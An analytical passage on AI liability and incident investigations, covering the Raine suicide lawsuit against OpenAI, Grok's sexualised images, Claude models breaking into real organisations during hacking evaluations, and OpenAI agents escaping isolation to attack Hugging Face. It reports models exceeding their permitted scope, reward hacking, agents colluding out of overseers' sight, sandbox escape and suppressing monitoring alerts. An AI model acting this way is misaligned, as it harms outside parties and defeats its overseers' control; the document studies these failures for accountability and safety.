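A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's plan, rather than a mistake in making one copy of it. California courts use two tests. A product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, the maker has to prove that the risks don't outweigh the benefits. A jury applying that test could compare ChatGPT with a version that continued the conversation but firmly withheld information about suicide methods.

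*Failure to warn* covers dangers that the maker knew or could have known about. OpenAI's post about long conversations helps the parents because it shows that the company understood the weakness by August 2025. The parents still have to prove what OpenAI knew, or should have known, by April.

Both claims come in a strict version, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and a negligence version, which does. Strict liability generally applies only to products, so OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes a federal judge in Florida who ruled, in a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, that its app was a product as far as the claims arose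 from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, whose design consists largely of what it will say. If OpenAI won this argument, the negligence claims would remain.

*Misuse* has a narrower meaning in product liability law than in AI safety, where it usually means using a working system to cause harm. A maker has to allow for *foreseeable misuse*, the wrong ways people can be expected to use its product. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will have difficulty proving that the misuse was unforeseeable, because it had written rules for conversations with suicidal users and built software to detect them. Its terms also forbid users to bypass its safeguards, which suggests that it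 expected some of them to try.

OpenAI's denial of causation is more promising. An *intervening cause* is a later event that contributes to the harm, and if it is independent and unexpected enough, it ends the responsibility of whoever acted earlier. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause that ended responsibility. They have made exceptions, such as where the defendant's wrongdoing produced an uncontrollable impulse, or where the defendant was responsible for the person's care, as a hospital is. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty might deter people from seeking help. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT made matters worse, which goes well beyond a failure to refer someone to a psychiatrist.

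If both sides bear some blame, California applies *comparative fault*. With total damages D and a share of fault f assigned to the person who died, the family receives

D × (1 − f)

If a jury put the damages at $10 million and Adam's share of the fault at 20%, his parents would receive $8 million. The jury would judge his conduct against that of a reasonably careful person of the same age and experience. Comparative fault is a more sensible way than the misuse defence to account for any fault the jury found in him, because it can reduce the damages without excusing OpenAI altogether.

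Particle.news also lists Section 230 among OpenAI's defences. This federal law protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It applies poorly to this case because ChatGPT wrote the replies itself.

### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive would remove some of these arguments. It doesn't apply to Adam's case, because he lived in California and it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. A company can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, so its terms of use can't serve as a waiver.

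Under Article 13, a company's liability to the victim stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, although the company may be able to recover money from the third party afterwards. If the victim's own fault contributed to the damage along with the defect, a court may reduce or remove the company's liability. Arguing that a user circumvented safeguards can therefore still help a company in Europe when the user is the person who was hurt.

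A court must still decide whether the product was defective, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. The preamble also classes software, but not information, as a product. A developer could argue, much as in the Florida case, that a chatbot's answer is information.

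The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Under this definition, use that breaks the terms of use can still be foreseeable, so the provider has to consider whether people were likely to break them. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess these risks in advance, but an ordinary chatbot is usually not in that category. The definition is close to what a security engineer would ask for, except that it covers only predictable behaviour and not the worst an adversary could do.

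### Sexualised images made with Grok

The victim and the user were different people in the disputes over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the last days of 2025, large numbers of users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to make them appear nearly naked. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

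Musk first blamed the users, writing on 3 January 2026 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then limited image generation to paying subscribers, and later said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations that month.

A threat model describes these events easily. The person in the photograph is the protected party, and she may never have used Grok. The adversary is the user, who needed no jailbreak because an ordinary request was enough. Intent alignment with the user did not protect her, since Grok was giving him what he wanted.

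Musk was right that the users were responsible, but this didn't excuse xAI, because both can be at fault. A user who publishes such an image may be committing a crime, including under a 2025 US law covering AI-made intimate images. The developer may be held responsible for building a tool that produced them on request. Under Article 13 of the European directive, the user's act would not reduce the liability of a defective product's maker to the woman depicted. She would still need to have suffered a recognised kind of damage, and humiliation alone might not qualify.

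When a user alters a woman's picture, blaming him gives her a second person to sue, even if he is anonymous or has no money. In Raine, however, the user was Adam himself, so any percentage of fault the jury assigns to him reduces what his parents receive by the same percentage.

Terms of use also came up in the Grok disputes. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January, alleging that Grok kept producing sexualised images of her after she objected. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms required her to bring the case there. Most victims of such images could more simply reply that they had never opened an account and so had never agreed to the terms.

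### Should the developer pay?

The best argument for developer liability is that nobody else can prevent the harm. OpenAI could measure how its safeguards performed in long conversations, see which users were in trouble, and change the model for all of them at once. Adam's parents didn't know about the conversations. Adam was the person least able to protect himself, and a threat to close his account for breaking the terms would be unlikely to deter somebody who was planning to die. Having to pay for such harm would also give companies more reason to delay a launch for another month of tests, and the cost of compensation, spread over hundreds of millions of users, would be small for each.

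Lawsuits can also reveal internal tests. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that even a company that eventually wins may first have to disclose its design decisions and risk assessments. This is a serious burden for the company, but outsiders have few other ways to learn what it knew.

The case against liability starts with causation. Suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI says its answer to the complaint includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. A chatbot company with enough users will also have many who die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. At the worldwide rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, a service with 800 million users would lose roughly 70,000 of them to suicide each year. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed explicit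 signs of suicidal planning or intent. A death that follows a sad conversation is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

Liability could also make chatbots worse for people who need them. A family may sue over a conversation that ended in a death, but nobody sues because a chatbot cut short a conversation that would have made a lonely man feel better. A company that is liable only for the first kind of mistake will tend to end conversations too early. If courts also expect it to call for help, it will have to monitor users more closely, with all the difficulties that followed Tumbler Ridge.

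In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This argument would be much less persuasive in the Raines' case if, as they allege, Adam stated his intentions plainly and more than once.

These objections are strong against a general duty to prevent suicide, and fairly strong against automatic termination of conversations. They are much weaker against a claim that ChatGPT supplied dangerous information to a boy who had said he was suicidal. OpenAI could have withheld that information without ending the conversation, checking anyone's identity or calling the police. The Raines would still have to prove that the information affected what Adam did, and OpenAI could still ask the jury to assign him a share of the fault.

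## Two diagnoses of Claude's break-ins during security tests

In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence relies partly on what the user did. In 2026 it emerged that Claude models had broken into the systems of several real organisations with no user involved. Anthropic had been testing how well the models could hack and thought the tests had no connection to the internet.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins mainly to a badly configured test. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also been misaligned. It found that they had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could harm somebody.

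### The four incidents

All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of secret information, called the flag. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prompt which systems were off limits. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the public versions, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

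| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied user data from a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and in one run deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
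| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised the company's name | It stopped by itself |

### The case for an operational failure

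In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. The models had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise, since designers deliberately add realistic details. Capture-the-flag exercises also instruct models to attack something. None of the models pursued a goal of its own or deliberately tried to escape, and the newest of the three stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

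If that is the whole story, the models were aligned in Christiano's sense but wrong about the facts, like his assistant who bought apples.

Some facts in the July report didn't fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It needed an email address to register an account, and at one point it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could get the address. Most human contestants would have begun to wonder by then whether the internet was real.

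By 31 August, Anthropic had moved to a mixed diagnosis. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named an operational security failure and two alignment issues, but did not settle whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that they were on the real internet.

### Was it an honest mistake?

The July diagnosis relied on the reasoning the models wrote for themselves between actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

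Researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell from the evidence that a system was real. They showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the rest.

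The comparison is a little unfair to the original model. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, and they hadn't read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. But a fair-minded reasoner could start from that prompt and still change its mind. Suppose it begins with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up on the real internet as in a simulation. After n independent pieces,

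odds that the internet is real = (1 / 99) × 2^n

The probability passes 50% at the seventh piece of evidence and 90% at the tenth, and Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the pieces are independent, because a single theory, that somebody had built a replica of the whole internet, would explain them all. The internal research model adopted that theory after running tests, while Mythos 5 never tested its theory systematically.

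The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was near zero, even though there was more evidence by then that real systems might be affected. It also admitted possible harm more often in what the researchers described as a private note that no operator would read (27%, against 13% otherwise).

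In one exchange, Claude put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. In all the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, the same challenge led it to claim certainty 56% of the time and to stop or scale back only 7% of the time.

These answers are good evidence of bias but weaker evidence of dishonesty. People also become more confident in a plan after committing to it, usually without noticing. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

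### Resampling

Resampling means rerunning a model from one point in a transcript, usually after editing what it sees. Anthropic's researchers cut Mythos 5's transcript just before it committed to publishing the package. They edited the output it saw, for example by adding details of a genuine or fake security certificate, then let it continue for five turns while another Claude model simulated replies from the outside world. A language model then judged whether Mythos 5 had gone ahead with publishing. The researchers repeated this for each version of the transcript to see whether the edit made any difference.

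If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real, adding signs that the target was real should have made it attack less. Adding them raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked in about 45% of reruns with or without them.

If the model had gone ahead only when it had no doubts, it could have done so in at most 12% of the reruns with signs of reality. Assuming that both figures describe the same reruns, the share in which it raised the possibility and went ahead anyway was at least

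0.88 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.33

"Might be real" is much weaker than "is real", so this doesn't show that the model knew. The break-in is still hard to excuse, for the same reason that someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a gun is loaded shouldn't point it at anybody.

When the researchers added a line stating that the server was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model therefore wasn't indifferent to attacking real systems, but it would continue on almost no evidence that a system was simulated and stop only when it had near-certain proof that the system was real.

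Part of the problem seems to have been that the model tended to continue what it had already started. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Resampling also has weaknesses. The rerun model starts from a transcript that may already contain bad behaviour, and it may just continue the pattern. The replies from the outside world are invented, and the grading model can be wrong. Grading errors probably affect two versions of a transcript about equally, so they matter less when the two are compared. The lack of any change is therefore more trustworthy than the 45% figure.

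### The other models

Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake, about whether it had permission. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's system. A business record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed its behaviour. But it touched the system in only 23% of reruns, down from about 69%, when a notice there forbade access, and in none when the operator added a firmer note. When researchers asked who exactly had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

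The internal research model was the most encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself. In reruns from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. Under either one, the July report gave the model too much credit, because its stopping may have been luck.

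Other reruns suggest that the setup contributed a lot. When researchers told this model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task as soon as the target became unreachable, but the command didn't work. It then looked for other machines, but tried to give up seven more times during the run. This is a large part of why Anthropic is less worried about that incident than about the other three.

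### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool turns activations into a written description, and another measures how closely they resemble the pattern that usually comes before a particular word.

The description tool indicated "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its notes that the environment was simulated. Patterns associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences where it described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. So Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it didn't write down.

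This is much weaker evidence than the resampling. The first tool can produce made-up details, and the difference found with the second is small. Some descriptions said that the model was "building a justification for continuing", but this could simply describe the argument for continuing that it was writing. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves. The second diagnosis doesn't depend on them, because going ahead after admitting a chance of real harm is reckless whatever was happening inside the model.

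### How often it happens

To find out how other models would behave, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
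|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

The bottom two models in the table were Anthropic's newer ones at the time. The company presents them as an improvement on Mythos 5, which they were, but they did no better than the two older models at the top. This test therefore mostly shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, rather than that Anthropic's models were steadily improving.

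Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often models meet impossible tasks of this kind in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model also said, correctly, that at least something in the situation was fake. By contrast, the July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

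A separate test measured how often models tried to get out of a sealed environment while doing software tasks unrelated to hacking. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to models that have just been told to attack something.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5, but it had given the model internet access deliberately, as was its normal practice at the time, rather than through a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A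 purely operational diagnosis can't explain these runs, because no one had left a connection open by mistake.

XenoSpectrum adds that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better. The models may have had better training, or they may be better at detecting that they are in a test. If they are detecting the test, the lower rates in the simulated exercise are weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

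### Cause and fault

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also says that Claude should behave appropriately when other protections fail. Both can be true because the harm needed two things to go wrong:

P(harm) = P(isolation fails) × P(model attacks outsiders | isolation fails)

Suppose isolation fails in one run in 1,000 and the model then attacks outsiders one time in five. The chance of harm is one in 5,000 per run. Either perfect isolation or a model that never attacked outsiders would reduce that chance to zero. Naming one failure as a cause of the harm therefore doesn't rule out the other.

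In the formula, isolation fails independently of the model. That was roughly right here because the connection was already open, but a capable and reckless model may also break the isolation itself, as OpenAI's models did before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Fault depends on what people could reasonably have done. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs in real time. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. That was careless for a test of hacking ability, though the mistake is easy to understand, because an exercise with only fictional companies doesn't look dangerous.

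Calling the model misaligned still leaves the company at fault, because Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early training tasks that taught it to respect boundaries. Employees found the version without those tasks much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one. It now says that removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The decision was defensible given what the company knew, but it put usability ahead of a small warning sign in the safety scores.

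An engineer could have used a threat model to identify the danger without knowing what Mythos 5 believed. The parties to protect are everyone on the internet outside the test, and the adversary is the model under test, which can run commands for many hours. The engineer would then have asked for several independent barriers, which would have been the right choice under either diagnosis.

The diagnosis matters more outside the test environment. If the models had only believed a false prompt, fixing the tests would be enough. If they tend to explain away evidence that gets in the way of a task, they may do so wherever people use them. Anthropic thinks this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing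 its uncertainty after the disclosures. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases the company considers much less severe, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

### Two kinds of repair

An operational diagnosis leads to better tests. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to check that each task can be solved, because a model given a target that doesn't work tends to look for another one. A monitor has to watch the run and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

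The company also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This small change is probably useful, because an instruction applies whether or not there is a connection. Once the old wording was false, it gave Claude a reason to distrust whatever it saw.

A diagnosis of misalignment leads to changes in training. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it suspects that training tasks a model can complete only by cheating contributed. It had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, during which it flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults. It is also adding deliberately impossible tasks and rewarding the model for stopping. In an experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these boundary-teaching tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale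 of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Teaching models to recognise when a task is real would help less than it might seem. Many of their training tasks are simulations, so a model that is unsure has decent grounds for guessing that it is in another one. It is safer to teach it to stay within the task's limits whether or not the task is real. If it treated everything as real, it would have to refuse the exercise altogether, so somebody has to tell it where the limits are, and stating them helps only if the model has learned to stay within them.

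Neither isolation nor training is enough alone. Isolation doesn't help when a model needs the internet to do its job, and training can't be the only protection in a test meant to find out what a new model will do. Anthropic therefore argues for layered defence, in which several measures each catch some of what the others miss. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but close to 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks.

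Anthropic found an example of this when it tested its existing monitors on the incidents. One of them, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing.

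The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents from the July report. Anthropic turns them off for these tests because they react to any instruction to hack and would block the exercise itself. Its newer monitors are designed specifically to detect attempts to get out of the test environment, and they reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tried them on the incidents. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors after it knew what to look for.

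### The independent review

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on language models to grade the results. The company has some credibility here because it replaced a flattering explanation with a less flattering one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, points out that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment. Closer study has usually turned up benign explanations, according to the essay, but in this case it weakened the benign explanation.

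Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic announced the agreement a day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

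According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation should establish, among other things, whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the root causes. In its own account, Anthropic is least certain about these two questions.

In late November 2026, METR's list of publications did not include a report on the incidents. It did include Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based only on Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can repeat part of the analysis of that incident. For the other three incidents, they have to rely on Anthropic's account.

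## OpenAI's models and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had ordered an attack. Anthropic's models, by contrast, reached other companies' systems through a connection that people had left open by mistake. A threat model has to include an adversary, and in the OpenAI case that could be the models, the company testing them, or both.

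### Describing an attack that nobody ordered

Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached some internal data and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company didn't yet know whether the attackers had used a commercial service or a model they ran themselves. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened.

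The assumption that a person was behind the attack was reasonable but wrong. The mistake made little difference to the immediate response, because Hugging Face had to shut out the intruder and replace the stolen credentials either way. For Hugging Face, the models were an adversary in the security engineer's sense, whatever they were trying to do.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with other companies' leading models, safeguards blocked the work because it involved malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The safeguards couldn't distinguish the victim of an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face used GLM instead, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access.

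OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and published a longer account on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of misalignment:

- Reward hacking, which means getting a good score by means the designers didn't intend.
- Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.
- Unauthorised communication between agents that should have been working alone.
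- Adoption of goals from other agents.

In the same account, OpenAI promises more monitoring and stronger isolation, with separate barriers around each test and around the wider network. Like Anthropic in September, it treats the incident as a failure of both alignment and security.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents (individual running copies of a model) had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off cheating as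 honest work. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The "700 attackers" were copies of two models rather than 700 separate wills, and one model accounted for about 95% of the activity. But the copies didn't all behave alike. Some read the others' messages and refused to take part. As the attack grew, 533 agents were using the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, however, and most never used the board. The 90% figure therefore describes how agents behaved among peers who were already attacking, and is weak evidence of how often a copy working alone would attack anyone.

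The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say they disclosed any important removals. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and its planned repairs from the assessment, and that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The assessment is the best public evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but it can't establish whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

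### The tasks no model had solved

The models were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Let N be the number of different tasks they discussed. The chance that a given task came up was

unsolved tasks: 0.93N / 198

other tasks: 0.07N / 700

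N cancels when the first is divided by the second, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI chose the tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. It also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get, to measure the most the models could do. An agent with an impossible task can use that extra reasoning to look for another way to pass.

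It could also have given up. OpenAI's technical report describes a training exercise that helps explain why so few did. OpenAI asked a model to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The model took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded it. Such behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI had not meant to teach this behaviour, but says faults are hard to avoid when it trains models on so many tasks.

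The 93% figure therefore fits both accounts of the incident. OpenAI supplied the impossible tasks, the models responded by cheating, and OpenAI's training had made cheating more likely. The figure doesn't separate these causes or show how many fewer agents would have joined the attack without the 198 tasks. Some of those tasks may be solvable, and agents stuck on hard problems also ran longer, which gave them more time to find the message board.

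Removing the tasks would have been sensible, but a customer can also give a model an impossible task, usually without knowing it.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their work. But these events weren't independent. The probability of all three is

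P(impossible task) × P(persists | impossible task) × P(meets other agents | both)

If each of the three has a 10% probability and they are independent, all three happen together once in 1,000 runs. If instead 22% of tasks are impossible, half the agents persist with them, and half of those find the others, it happens in about 5.5% of runs. Apart from the 22%, these figures are invented. Even the lower estimate isn't very reassuring, since it means about 20 agents in 20,000, and any agent that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

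California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, because it put growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has withheld details of those incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

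OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The allegation of 80 losses of control is alarming but hard to interpret. The incidents might range from an agent leaving a note where it shouldn't to an agent breaking into a company, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing the number of tests. In late July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. The state alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including one on foreign government databases of health information.

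OpenAI's timeline is the better evidence that the attack was foreseeable. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents misusing the research network during an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

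OpenAI can reply that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, and that the leaders handling the July response didn't know what the message board meant. Whether an event was foreseeable also depends on how precisely you describe it. Nobody could have predicted that agents would enter Hugging Face on 11 July, but after 5 July it was easy to predict that these models might get out again and harm someone else's system. Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the decision to resume the tests is harder to defend than the original decision to run them.

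The two sides also differ over how OpenAI found out. According to the state, the company says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July led its staff to the evidence, and that they contacted Hugging Face the next day. In both accounts, OpenAI recognised its models' part in the attack only after Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack.

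### What each account can hide

Calling the model the attacker is accurate, but it omits the role of people at OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", and nobody has produced evidence otherwise. But people at OpenAI turned off the safeguards that customers' models have, let the June run continue, and didn't apply their monitors of models' written reasoning to these tests. Turning off the safeguards was defensible for the same reason as in Anthropic's tests, but it made monitoring more important. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though it improved that system after studying the incident.

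As with Anthropic's tests, a threat model that named OpenAI's models as the adversary would have exposed the danger. Here the engineer would also have had to assume that the models could help each other, and to ask who could stop a test and on what evidence. The company must contain a model it names as an adversary, but the model is a poor candidate for blame because it can't pay damages.

The two uses mix easily. In a statement from her office, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said both that OpenAI had "badly managed a security test" and that "The AI weaponized itself". Both describe part of what happened, but only the first identifies a party that a court can order to act differently.

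Treating the incident purely as a careless experiment has the opposite weakness, because it blames only the instructions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that the model "was doing what it was asked", according to the forum post *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just ...*. This explanation is less convincing because one agent recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope. It wrote that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI.

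The tendency could recur outside hacking tests. The model that changed the time on a post was doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the attack, wasn't a research prototype like the main model. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI found in the autumn that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

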